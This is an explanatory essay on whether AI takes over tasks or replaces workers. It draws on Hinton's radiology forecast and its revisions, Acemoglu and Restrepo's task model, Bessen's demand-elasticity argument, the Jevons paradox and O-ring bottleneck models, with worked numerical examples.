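# Does AI take over tasks or replace workers? Radiology, other occupations and the history of automation

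## The claim and the words it uses

The fear that machines will leave people without work is old, and John Maynard Keynes named it "technological unemployment" in 1930. Today the fear is about artificial intelligence. Much of the argument depends on the difference between a task, such as reading one X-ray, and the job of the person who does it. Someone can expect AI to take over many tasks and still deny that it will put people out of work. Radiology, in which physicians use X-rays, CT scans and other images to diagnose and treat disease, became a favourite example because a famous computer scientist forecast its end.

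### Hinton's forecast and its revisions

On 27 October 2016 the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups, held a conference on the economics of machine learning at the Rotman School of Management in Toronto. One speaker was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on examples. According to the University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence*, Hinton was then splitting his working week between the university and Google. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics eight years later.

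Hinton compared radiologists with the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, since a machine could gather far more experience than a doctor. He added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," a hedge that some retellings leave out. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* gives the fullest wording, in a cover feature from November 2026, after both deadlines had passed.

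The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers no objection from the other researchers on the stage. Gans separates the statement into a prediction and a prescription. The prediction is that AI will do the diagnostic work in radiology without human help, and Hinton was an expert on this. The prescription, to stop training people, follows from the prediction only if three conditions outside computer science hold: radiologists do little besides reading images, the number of images stays roughly the same, and hospitals are allowed to do without a physician's signature.

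Hinton has since withdrawn most of his recommendation but still stands by most of his prediction. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports an email in which he admitted that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He wrote that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. He expected that within a few years, an AI and a radiologist together would interpret most medical images.

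Hinton retracted the forecast more fully in June 2026, in an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He called it a "bad prediction" and gave two reasons. Cheaper and faster reading leads to more scans, so greater efficiency need not reduce the number of radiologists. He had also misunderstood the job, having based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not much like people and had found a post interpreting scans all day without talking to anyone. John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, had made much the same point in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, saying that the forecasters understood computer vision but not radiology. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but he said he did not know whether there would then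 be more radiologists or fewer.

We can only guess how late the forecast is running. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, an undated summary of a talk, reports that Hinton put the error at about a factor of three, which would move the five-year date from 2021 to about 2031.

### The opposite lesson

Meanwhile, the United States has a shortage of radiologists, even though it has about a tenth more of them than ten years ago, and their average pay is above half a million dollars. Many commentators now cite Hinton's forecast to argue the opposite of what he meant. They usually cite it against newer warnings, above all that of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. He told the news site Axios in 2025 that half of all junior office jobs might disappear within five years, perhaps within one, but has since softened the claim.

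Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*, quotes Huang as saying that "AI automates tasks away, but it doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs." Huang has an interest in the answer, since his company sells the chips on which much of the world's AI runs. He argues that a job has a purpose, which remains when any one task that serves it is automated. Chicago Booth's feature makes the same distinction: "Reading a scan is a task. Radiology is a job." Huang extends the argument from radiologists to software engineers, saying that if AI writes the code, companies will attempt more ambitious things and hire more engineers to do them.

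Others have generalized from radiology to the rest of the economy more carefully. Deena Mousa, in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, pointed out that radiology, with its digital inputs, pattern recognition and clear benchmarks, looks almost designed for automation. If AI were about to wipe out jobs, Mousa argued, it should have shown there first. Mousa added that many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs resemble radiology, but limited the lesson to the first years after AI arrives in a field. Gans compared radiology to the canary in a coal mine. A dead canary may have died of something else, but a live one is good evidence that the air is safe. The inference is sound if radiologists were at least as easy to replace as other workers, which depends on law, insurance and the demand for scans as much as on software.

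### Task, occupation, exposure, elasticity

A task is a unit of work that yields an output. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* gives the example of a company that makes and sells shirts. Its tasks are designing, knitting, processing, accounting and selling, and for each one it chooses between people, machines that people operate, software and robots. An occupation is a set of tasks that one kind of worker usually does. Radiologists, for example, detect abnormalities, check them against the patient's history, judge how urgent they are, tell the treating doctor and sign the report.

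Exposure is a measure of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Researchers typically take a list of the tasks in each occupation, judge whether AI could help with each one, and add up the results. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main measures and concludes that they capture what is technically feasible but leave out the costs, laws and social obstacles that determine whether anyone adopts the technology. It also concludes that the measures do not show whether exposure is good or bad for workers. Newspapers often treat exposure as a danger rating, which the word suggests.

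*Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares two such scores with what happened to American occupations between 2019 and 2024. Occupations that scored high on a measure based on use of Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot gained both jobs and pay. Occupations that an older study had rated at high or moderate risk of computerisation did worse on employment than low-risk ones, though their wages also rose. The two scores were therefore related to employment in different ways, and neither works as a forecast of job loss. The comparison is weaker evidence that AI is harmless, because the period includes a pandemic and ends only two years after ChatGPT appeared.

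Elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If scans become one percent cheaper and doctors order two percent more of them, the elasticity is 2; if they order half a percent more, it is 0.5. Economists call demand elastic when the figure is above 1. Demand can also respond to waiting time, and doctors order more scans when results come back in a day instead of three. Hinton now bases much of the revised forecast on this idea. Hinton told Big Technology that demand is elastic for health care and much less so for call centres, because people do not ring up about their bills more often when the calls become cheaper to answer. Hinton expects AI to replace the people who answer those calls.

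### Four meanings of "replacement"

When someone says that AI will or will not replace workers, "replace" can mean any of four things. A machine may take over a task from a person. An employer may dismiss a worker. An occupation may shrink because employers hire fewer people into it. Labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines, software and firms, may fall. These changes can happen together or separately.

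Ten people work in an office that settles insurance claims. Each claim takes an hour and each person works 40 hours a week, so the office settles 400 claims a week. The manager then buys software that takes over one task, copying details from the claimant's form into the records, which used to take 12 minutes per claim. Over 400 claims, the software frees 80 hours a week, the working time of two people.

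Whether the office still needs those two people depends on how much work comes in. If it cuts its fee from $50 to $45 and insurers respond by sending 500 claims, the work fills 400 hours at 48 minutes per claim, and all ten people stay. This requires quite elastic demand, since a 10 percent cut in the fee must bring in 25 percent more claims. If the fee and the number of claims stay the same, there is only enough work for eight. Suppose the manager dismisses nobody, but waits for two people to retire and doesn't replace them. The staff could then truthfully say that nobody in the office had lost a job to AI, but the office would employ a fifth fewer people than before, and the two people it would otherwise have hired would lose out.

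| | Before the software | More claims come in | Claims stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a week | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Fee per claim | $50 | $45 | $50 |
| Income a week | $20,000 | $22,500 | $20,000 |
| Staff | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Dismissals | – | none | none |
| Weekly pay per person | $1,500 | $1,575 | $1,500 |
| Labour's share of income | 75% | 70% | 60% |

The last row leaves out rent and other purchases, so all income goes either to the staff or to the owners of the office and the software. Labour's share falls in both cases because income grew faster than pay, even in the case where everybody keeps a job and gets a 5 percent rise. More generally, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) showed in *Automation and New Tasks* that in their model of the economy, automation always lowers labour's share of the value that firms add, because it moves tasks from people to capital. This can happen while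 employment rises.

Task displacement means the first of the four outcomes, whatever happens to the number of people employed. Worker replacement means that fewer people work in an occupation because machines do its work, whether they leave through layoffs or through retirement, as in the claims office. Layoffs get more attention because firms announce them; Snap and Block, for instance, both gave AI as a reason for cutting thousands of staff. Hires that never happen are harder to see. Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026) suggested in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that AI has spared the occupation and "may be eliminating the way in", since beginners used to learn on the routine work that AI now does. They run training schemes and gave no figures on the hiring of beginners, and their own numbers describe a shortage of the technologists who take the images. The review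 by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues has firmer but mixed evidence. American companies that adopted AI hired fewer junior employees, while Danish data showed effects of less than one percent.

Hinton's advice in 2016 was itself advice about hiring. To stop training radiologists would have shrunk the profession without a single dismissal.

### The argument in six premises

The lesson that people now draw from radiology is that AI takes over tasks without replacing workers. Few of its supporters spell out everything it needs. In full, the argument has six premises:

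1. Jobs are bundles of tasks, and a machine can take over some of the tasks while people go on doing the rest.
2. Partial automation can sustain employment, because it makes the work cheaper, customers buy more of it, and the tasks that remain still need people.
3. Radiology shows this happening: AI has entered the reading of images, and the number of radiologists has grown.
4. Other jobs resemble radiology in the respects that kept radiologists employed.
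5. AI will spread through the economy as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which leaves workers and employers time to adjust.
6. People will keep the tasks that remain, and people will do the new tasks that appear.

The fifth premise is in tension with the third. A general-purpose technology has many uses, spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Automating radiology is only one use of AI, and its pace may depend as much on hospitals, insurers and medical law as on AI itself.

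The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan accepts the lesson but questions even the first premise. In a remark quoted by Simon Willison, he said he could not find any task that anyone had identified at which human radiologists still beat AI, yet the number of radiologists is growing. He concluded that the picture of a job as a bundle of tasks may be incomplete. He added that most people would deny that their own job splits into well-defined tasks whose automation would automate the whole, but they believe it of other people's jobs because they know less about them.

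Hinton and the optimists disagree about the fourth premise. Hinton accepts the explanation for radiology but not for call centres. The interviewer for Big Technology was not convinced that call centres are different, and said makers of customer-service AI report that software now handles password resets and human agents spend longer on each remaining call. That would be task displacement with more human time per call, but it doesn't show how many agents the centre employs.

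The sixth premise matters most over the long run, and one of the lesson's own advocates attaches a condition to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, interviewed Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, who expects most jobs to be reasonably safe in the medium run. He argued that when AI takes one or two tasks from a doctor, the doctor spends more time on the others. But he limited his forecast to a world without artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do all of the tasks.

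## How the task model divides work between people and machines

The task model is a mathematical version of the idea that a job is a bundle of tasks. It treats production as a long list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, and much of the research on automation and employment now uses some version of it. Economists can use the model to calculate how much cheaper a machine has to be before partial automation leaves workers as a whole no worse off. At least in the short run, the machine has to be a good deal cheaper than most people would guess.

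### Routine and non-routine tasks

D. G. Champernowne modelled an economy of this kind in 1961. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied machines that save labour but require more capital, and concluded that firms adopt them only in countries with high productivity. This is because even when a machine can do a task, whether a firm buys it depends on wages. A machine that saves an hour of work may be worth buying where that hour costs $30 but not where it costs $2.

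Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked which tasks computers take over. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with keeping records or moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. A task is non-routine if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had already observed that "We can know more than we can tell." Their examples of non-routine tasks were driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque, which most adults can do without being able to explain how.

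Crossing this distinction with the one between mental and manual work gave four kinds of task, each with its own prediction.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental work | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace people. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing. Computers make people more productive. |
| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Machines replace people. | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers change little. |

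To test the predictions, Autor and colleagues matched American census and survey data from 1960 to 1998 with the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a government catalogue of what each job requires. They ranked jobs by how much of each kind of task they involved in 1960, setting the average for that year at 50. By 1998 the average had risen to about 59 for non-routine analytic work and 62 for non-routine dealings with other people, and had fallen to 44 for routine mental work. The shift was strongest in the industries that adopted computers fastest, where it had been small in the 1960s, before the computers arrived. They calculated that such shifts could explain 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers after 1970, and that almost half of this effect came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same. Because the tasks changed while the job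 remained, this is good evidence for the first premise of the radiology argument.

One entry in the table is out of date. It lists medical diagnosis among the tasks at which computers help people. Autor and colleagues based this on the computers of their day, which needed explicit instructions. They mentioned in a footnote that pattern-recognition software, such as neural networks, was under development but had so far mattered little. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. In 2016, Hinton in effect predicted that reading images would soon move from the right-hand column to the left. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that the distinction between routine and non-routine work is no longer enough to tell which tasks generative AI will affect. They prefer to separate simple tasks from complex ones, according to how much knowledge and context a task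 requires, how clear its goal is and how far it depends on other tasks.

The general scheme still holds despite this failure, because it requires some boundary between people's tasks and machines' tasks but not that particular one. It also distinguishes tasks from skills, which *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) describes as a worker's stock of capabilities. A machine can therefore take over a task and do it quite differently from the person who used to do it.

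### A line of tasks with a moving boundary

In 2011 Daron Acemoglu and David Autor set out a version of the model in which workers of different skill levels compete with one another, and with machines, for tasks. In papers published in 2018 and 2019, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the version most economists now use. Its main addition is that new tasks can appear.

Acemoglu and Restrepo place all the tasks of an industry, or of a whole economy, along a line from N − 1 on the left to N on the right. The further right a task is, the better people are at it relative to machines. Machines can do every task to the left of a boundary, I, and only people can do the tasks to the right of it. The model also assumes that wages are high enough, relative to the price of machines, for firms to use a machine wherever one can do the task. This excludes Zeira's case, in which the machine exists but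 nobody buys it.

All the tasks together produce the output, Y. In the simplest case, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, the formula is

ln Y = ∫ ln y(z) dz, taken along the line from N − 1 to N,

where y(z) is the amount of task z that people or machines do. In words, doing 10 percent more of the tasks on any tenth of the line raises output by about 1 percent, whichever tenth it is. Firms then spend the same amount on every equal stretch of the line. If people do the tasks on 70 percent of it, they earn 70 percent of the income, so

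labour share = N − I

wage bill = Y × (N − I)

Acemoglu and Restrepo measure the demand for labour by the wage bill, the total amount that employers pay workers. A fall in the wage bill can mean lower pay, fewer jobs or both, depending on how many people are still willing to work when pay drops.

All three effects follow from the second equation. When machines learn to do more, the boundary I moves to the right and the stretch N − I gets shorter. The resulting loss to workers is the displacement effect. But firms automate a task because it saves money, and the saving raises output, Y, which increases the demand for people in the tasks they still do. This is the productivity effect. Over a short stretch of line its size is

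growth of output = ln (cost of the task with a worker ÷ cost with a machine) × length of the stretch.

New tasks move N, the right end of the line, further to the right. The line keeps its length, so old tasks that machines did drop out at the left while people take on new ones at the right. This lengthening of the stretch N − I is the reinstatement effect. NBER gives the internet as an example of a technology that both removes and creates work. It probably reduced the demand for corporate librarians and created work for web designers and people who improve a site's ranking in search engines.

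Software that helps workers do a task faster, without taking it over, does not move the boundary between people and machines. In the model, this complementary use has no displacement effect. Whether workers gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how readily producers shift between tasks when relative costs change (σ is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case). With a labour share of 0.7 and σ at 0.8, the value Acemoglu and Restrepo prefer, making workers 10 percent more productive at their tasks raises demand for labour by about 6 percent. It would lower demand only if σ were below 0.3, which they consider implausible for the economy as a whole.

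### A worked example

If machines do 30 percent of the tasks in an economy, people do 70 percent and output is 100, then the wage bill is 70 and the owners of the machines receive 30. If machines then take over another 10 percent of all tasks, the labour share falls to 0.6. For the wage bill to stay at 70, output would have to grow by 16.7 percent, to about 116.7 (70 ÷ 0.6).

Suppose that, at current wages and machine prices, a machine costs on average 30 percent less than a worker on the newly automated tasks. The logarithm of 1 ÷ 0.7 is 0.357, and a tenth of that is 0.036, so output grows by about 3.6 percent, to 103.6. Workers receive 60 percent of this, so their wage bill falls by about 11 percent, from 70 to 62.2, while machine owners' income rises from 30 to 41.5.

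The table repeats the calculation for larger savings on the same tasks.

| Average saving on the newly automated tasks | Growth of output | Change in the wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6% | −11.2% |
| 50% | 7.2% | −8.1% |
| 78.6% | 16.7% | 0 |
| 90% | 25.9% | +7.9% |

Workers lose the same tenth of the line in every row, and with it a seventh of their share of income. The rows differ only in how much new demand for labour offsets that loss. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker displaces that worker as completely as a much cheaper one does, but it adds little to output and so creates little demand for people elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so so" and, contrary to much of the popular debate, consider them a greater threat to workers than "brilliant" ones. Firms still have reason to adopt them, since any saving lowers their own costs. They may automate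 even when society saves nothing, if taxes or other distortions make labour cost employers more than it costs society.

The cost saving needed for automation to raise the wage bill also grows as automation proceeds, because each further step removes a larger proportion of the work people have left. At a labour share of 0.7, one more small step raises the wage bill only if the machine does the task for less than about 24 percent of what a worker costs. At a labour share of 0.5 the figure is under 14 percent, and at 0.3 it is under 4 percent.

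New tasks can make up the loss. If people gain new tasks equal to a tenth of the line, at its right-hand end, their share returns to 0.7 and the wage bill rises to at least 72.5, which is more than the original 70. About three-quarters as many new tasks would be enough to bring the wage bill back to 70, even if they added nothing to output.

All these figures assume a fixed stock of machines and a fixed number of workers, and the result is sensitive to this. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, instead assumes that the economy can produce as many machines as firms want at a constant cost. The owners of machines then cannot raise their prices when demand grows, so the whole gain from automation goes to workers. In the example, the average wage rises by about 6 percent instead of falling by 11, although the labour share still drops to 0.6. This requires the stock of machines to grow by almost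 two-thirds, which takes time. A fixed stock is a reasonable assumption for the first years after a technology arrives, and one that grows with demand is reasonable for the long run. The same 30 percent saving can therefore lower or raise wages, depending on which assumption an economist chooses.

An average wage also doesn't show who gains. In Restrepo's version of the model, people belong to groups with different skills. A group can lose pay and jobs if machines take over its tasks, its members cannot move to other tasks and the gains in productivity are modest, while other groups may be better off. Skilled artisans lost pay and jobs in this way to spinning and weaving machines during the Industrial Revolution. The robots and software of recent decades have mostly displaced people in the middle of the pay scale.

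Automation lowers the labour share more reliably than it lowers wages. When σ is below 1, tasks that machines do more cheaply also take up a smaller part of total costs, which restores some of the labour share. Restrepo shows that this never fully offsets the loss, so compared with others, a firm or industry that automates always ends up paying a smaller share of its income to workers.

### Displacement and reinstatement in the United States since 1947

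Nobody can observe the boundary I directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred its movements from what American industries paid to workers and to capital. They took the growth of the wage bill per head of population and subtracted the parts with other explanations. The first is the growth of output, called the productivity effect. The second is the shift of business between industries with high and low labour shares, as when spending moves from factory goods to services. The third is the effect of changes in the relative prices and quality of labour and machines, which alter the labour share even when nobody reassigns a task. They attributed the remainder to changes in how tasks are divided between people and machines.

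In one industry, the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent over five years, a drop of about 5.1 percent. Wages rise by 15 percent relative to the cost of machines over the same period, but workers also become 7.5 percent more effective relative to machines, so the relative price of labour, adjusted for effectiveness, rises by about 7.5 percent. With σ at 0.8, this increase should raise the labour share by about 0.6 percent, because firms cannot easily do without the tasks that have become more expensive. The method adds this expected 0.6 percent rise to the 5.1 percent drop and attributes the total, 5.7 percent, to automation because nothing else explains it.

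An industry with a negative remainder over a five-year period counts towards displacement, and one with a positive remainder counts towards reinstatement. This procedure understates both, because an industry that automates a tenth of its work and creates an equal amount of new work in the same five years shows no change.

From 1947 to 1987, displacement and reinstatement were about equal across 60 industries, and the wage bill per person grew by 2.5 percent a year. Over the next three decades, across 61 industries, displacement was much larger than before and reinstatement much smaller. Growth in the wage bill per person slowed to 1.33 percent a year and almost stopped after 2000. The demand for labour had grown roughly in step with productivity until the late 1990s, but not afterwards. Manufacturing fared worst, with displacement reducing its demand for labour by about 30 percent between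 1987 and 2017, according to NBER.

A later paper that Acemoglu co-wrote quantifies the change, and Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* reports the figures for industries that adopted automation.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 17% | 16% |
| Reinstatement | 19% | 10% |
| Displacement per year | 0.43% | 0.55% |
| Reinstatement per year | 0.48% | 0.34% |

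Total displacement was similar in the two periods, but the second was eleven years shorter, so annual displacement was about a third higher and annual reinstatement more than a quarter lower. Robohub describes the percentages as shares of jobs. If the later paper follows the 2019 method, they are changes in the demand for labour, which includes pay, and can't be converted directly into numbers of people.

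When reapers and other machines spread on American farms between 1850 and 1910, the reassignment of tasks reduced the overall demand for labour only slightly. The labour share fell in agriculture but rose in the rest of the economy, where people took up new work as machinists, clerks, conductors and managers. The data for this period are much cruder, with only two sectors and no separate figures for the prices of labour and machines, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to set σ to 1. Comparing this period with the years after 1987 still suggests that the later years were unusual as much for weak reinstatement as for fast automation.

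The reliability of these findings depends on the remainder, because anything else that lowers the labour share will look like automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the most obvious alternative, that machines or workers simply became better at the tasks they already did. With σ at 0.8 and a labour share of 60 percent, a 1 percent improvement in workers' effectiveness changes the labour share by only 0.08 percent. To explain what happened, the improvements would have had to be several times as large as the economy's total recorded productivity growth. They also found that the remainder was more negative in industries with more robots and more positive in those with more new job titles, but robots alone accounted for only 17 percent of the differences between industries.

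Market power is a harder problem because the model assumes competition and so treats every dollar that does not go to workers as payment to capital for doing tasks. If some firms raised their prices and kept the profit, the labour share would fall in their industries without any machine taking over a task, but the method would still record displacement. The broad pattern of strong displacement in manufacturing and a weak supply of new work after 1987 is plausible, but the exact sizes of these effects are less certain. The data end in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so they contain almost nothing about generative AI.

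### Tasks, jobs and firms

The model's mathematics requires a machine to be a perfect substitute for a person within each task. Restrepo defends this assumption for narrowly defined tasks, such as welding car parts, where a robot can replace a person, or receiving and dispatching sales orders, where software can. The assumption is more accurate for narrower tasks, but these are hard to list and measure, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object, and they change as the technology does. If "reading a scan" is one task, software that finds a shadow on the lung but ignores the patient's history is not a perfect substitute for a radiologist. If the task is divided into finding the shadow, measuring it and comparing it with last year's scan, software may match a person at each step, but someone still has to combine the results, a task missing from the list. Narayanan's doubt about treating jobs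 as bundles of tasks is most convincing here. Restrepo's framework can include machines that need people to tend them, or customers who prefer dealing with a person, but only if the researcher knows about them in advance.

A second gap is that the basic model does not group tasks into occupations. It treats labour as hours that can go to any task still open to people. In the model, the wage bill changes by the same amount whether software takes over 30 percent of what every radiologist does or everything that 30 percent of radiologists do. The two cases are quite different for the radiologists. In the first, every radiologist still has a job to do, though a hospital may in time need fewer of them, as the claims office did when no extra claims came in. The number of jobs then depends on demand for that occupation's work and on how much the remaining tasks slow down the rest, neither of which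 the economy-wide equations describe.

People often point out that companies hire more staff after they automate, and most of the studies that Restrepo reviews do find that adopters grow relative to their competitors. The task model predicts this even when automation reduces employment overall. For example, two firms with 100 workers each make the same product. One of them automates, needs a third fewer workers for each unit, cuts its price and wins so many customers that its staff grows to 105, while its rival shrinks to 60. Total output has risen by about 9 percent, but the industry employs 35 fewer people. The growth of a hospital group or software company that adopts AI is therefore weak evidence that AI does not replace workers, unless one also knows what happened to its competitors.

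The standard model also leaves out the time it takes people to adjust. It compares the economy before automation with the economy after everyone has adjusted, and it assumes that displaced workers find other tasks at whatever wage clears the market. In practice, people spend months unemployed or find that their skills do not fit the vacancies. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, newer versions add these frictions, and including them could change the conclusion about whether a technology leaves people better off.

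The model's most important gap is that it does not explain where new tasks come from. They appear when N increases, and the model simply assumes that increase. In 2018, Acemoglu and Restrepo gave a partial explanation, which is that automation can make it more profitable to invent uses for labour, and this pushes automation and the creation of new tasks back towards balance. But they also list the supply of skills, tax and research policy, and company strategies among the things that decide whether enough new work appears, and the record after 1987 shows that the balance can fail for thirty years. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no academic study that attempts to predict new occupations systematically. The model also assumes that people have a greater advantage over machines in new tasks than in old ones. It is not known whether this assumption, which was safe for looms and tractors,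 holds for AI.

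## When automating part of a job raises or lowers employment in it

The task model does not follow individual occupations, so it cannot predict how many lawyers or accounting clerks will keep their jobs once software does part of the work. In May 2026 Dario Amodei was optimistic, saying that if AI takes over 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the same change could leave lawyers with less to do and clients needing fewer of them. For everyone to stay and do the last tenth, customers would have to buy ten times as much of the service as before. Employment therefore depends largely on demand, but also on how the remaining tasks affect the value of the automated ones and how many people can do the remaining tasks.

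### Demand that grows and then runs out

In 1958 American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed over 300,000 production workers, and steelworks employed over 500,000. By 2011 the mills employed 16,000 and the steelworks 100,000. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, attributes most of the decline to technology and changing demand, and some to trade. Yet both industries had added workers for decades before the decline, even as machines made each worker far more productive. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold.

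Bessen explains both the growth and the decline by the elasticity of demand, e. Suppose labour is the only cost and competition passes every saving on to customers. A 1 percent rise in output per hour then lowers the price by about 1 percent, which raises sales by e percent, so that

change in employment = (e − 1) × change in output per hour.

Employment grows if the elasticity of demand (e) is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The pace of technical progress does not affect whether employment grows or shrinks. When demand is elastic, faster progress adds jobs faster, contrary to the common view that AI threatens jobs because it improves so quickly.

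Elasticity can change as a product gets cheaper. Bessen draws on Jules Dupuit's 1844 observation that people put the same good to many uses and value some uses more than others. People value cloth for a first set of clothes much more than cloth for curtains. In a hypothetical market, customers have 100 possible uses for a service, with values spread evenly from $0 to $100, and an hour of labour costs $20.

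| Price | Hours of work per unit | Units sold | Total hours | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| $50 | 2.5 | 50 | 125 | 1 |
| $20 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 0.25 |
| $10 | 0.5 | 90 | 45 | 0.11 |

As the work gets faster, total hours rise by more than half, then fall back to their starting level and keep falling, even though customers' preferences don't change. At $20, customers already buy the service for nearly everything they want it for, so a further price cut brings in little new business.

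Bessen fitted a curve of this kind to two centuries of American data. His estimates of the elasticity, which he calls very rough, fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. The curves fit the data closely, but a flexible curve will usually fit a long, smooth trend. The timing is stronger evidence, because rising incomes alone would not explain why consumption rose sharply after particular inventions had made each product cheaper, such as the Bessemer process for steel and Ford's assembly line for cars.

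The argument implies that AI will add jobs where it meets large unmet needs and cut them where customers already have about as much as they want. In one early case that fits the first prediction, the number of paralegals grew while software that searches legal documents spread through American litigation. But Bessen limited the forecast to ten or twenty years. Demand for financial and health services may be elastic now but not later, and where machines do the whole job, demand no longer affects employment in it. Full automation had been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen counts only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation.

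### The Jevons paradox

Optimists often use coal as an example when they argue that demand will grow. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the British economist William Stanley Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically meant using less of it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), James Watt's steam engine got more than twice as much power from the same amount of coal, and demand for coal tripled. Maksymov, an accounting professor quoted in the article, expects AI to have the same effect on work, even in the industries most exposed to it. His evidence is that employment grew faster in the major occupational groups that adopted computers heavily than in the others.

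If human labour takes the place of coal in the paradox, people may do more work in total when each unit of output needs less labour, as in the upper part of the table above. This happens only if demand is elastic enough, and the example of coal does not show that demand is that elastic elsewhere. Even for coal, John Maynard Keynes found the argument "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

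Employment in a service can fall even as people use more of it, though people who cite Jevons often confuse the two. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy more of the service when it gets cheaper, but fewer people work to provide it. Growth in the number of scans or computer programs therefore does not prove that employment is growing. The analogy with coal also fails when a machine does the whole of a job, because the better engine still burned coal, whereas the machine uses none of that occupation's labour, however much of the service people buy.

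### Bottleneck tasks

In 1986 a faulty rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although nearly everything else on board worked. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks spoils the result. In the simplest version, output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

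If a worker does each of ten tasks at 99 percent of perfect quality, the result has 90 percent of its full value, but at 95 percent on each task it has only 60 percent. Kremer used the model to explain why highly skilled people work together and why pay rises steeply with skill. In 2015 David Autor applied it to automation, arguing that when a machine makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps that people still do become more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes this passage.

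In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) also account for the worker's time. A worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among tasks, and how well each task is done depends on the hours spent on it. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

Someone who spends 40 hours a week on five equally important tasks gives each of them 8 hours. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the other four get 10 hours each. The Chicago economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out a version of the model in which quality rises in proportion to time, so each of the four improves by 25 percent. Because the improvements multiply, the worker's output rises by a factor of 1.25⁴, or 2.44. The machine need not even be good. If it takes over k of n tasks, output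 rises as long as

machine's quality ÷ worker's old quality > ((n − k) ÷ n)^((n − k) ÷ k),

which for one task in five is 0.41. A machine less than half as good as the worker would still raise output.

That number is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that more time always brings proportionally better work. If quality rose only with the square root of the time spent, output would increase by a factor of 1.56 instead of 2.44. For a task a worker already did nearly perfectly, extra hours would add almost nothing. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, and the argument applies best to work such as negotiation or difficult diagnosis, where attention is scarce and mistakes have serious consequences.

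A bottleneck task is one that still needs a person and without which the rest of the work has little value. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating the tasks around a bottleneck can raise the income of the person who does the bottleneck task. They conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, because the scores add up tasks one by one. But making workers more valuable does not necessarily create more jobs. An employer may use the freed time to improve the work or to have each person do more of it. In the second case, the number of people the employer needs again depends on demand.

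The protection also weakens as fewer tasks are left to automate. Imas considers a firm that could automate one task for $10 million. If 19 other tasks in the job still need a person, the firm has to keep paying that person. If it is the last task, automating it saves the whole salary, so the firm has a much stronger reason to spend the money. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers and warehouse workers, whose jobs consist of a few core tasks, than about management consultants, whose jobs have seven or eight. A reader who commented on the essay concluded that people in jobs with many linked tasks would become "more and more valuable" and then lose their jobs abruptly.

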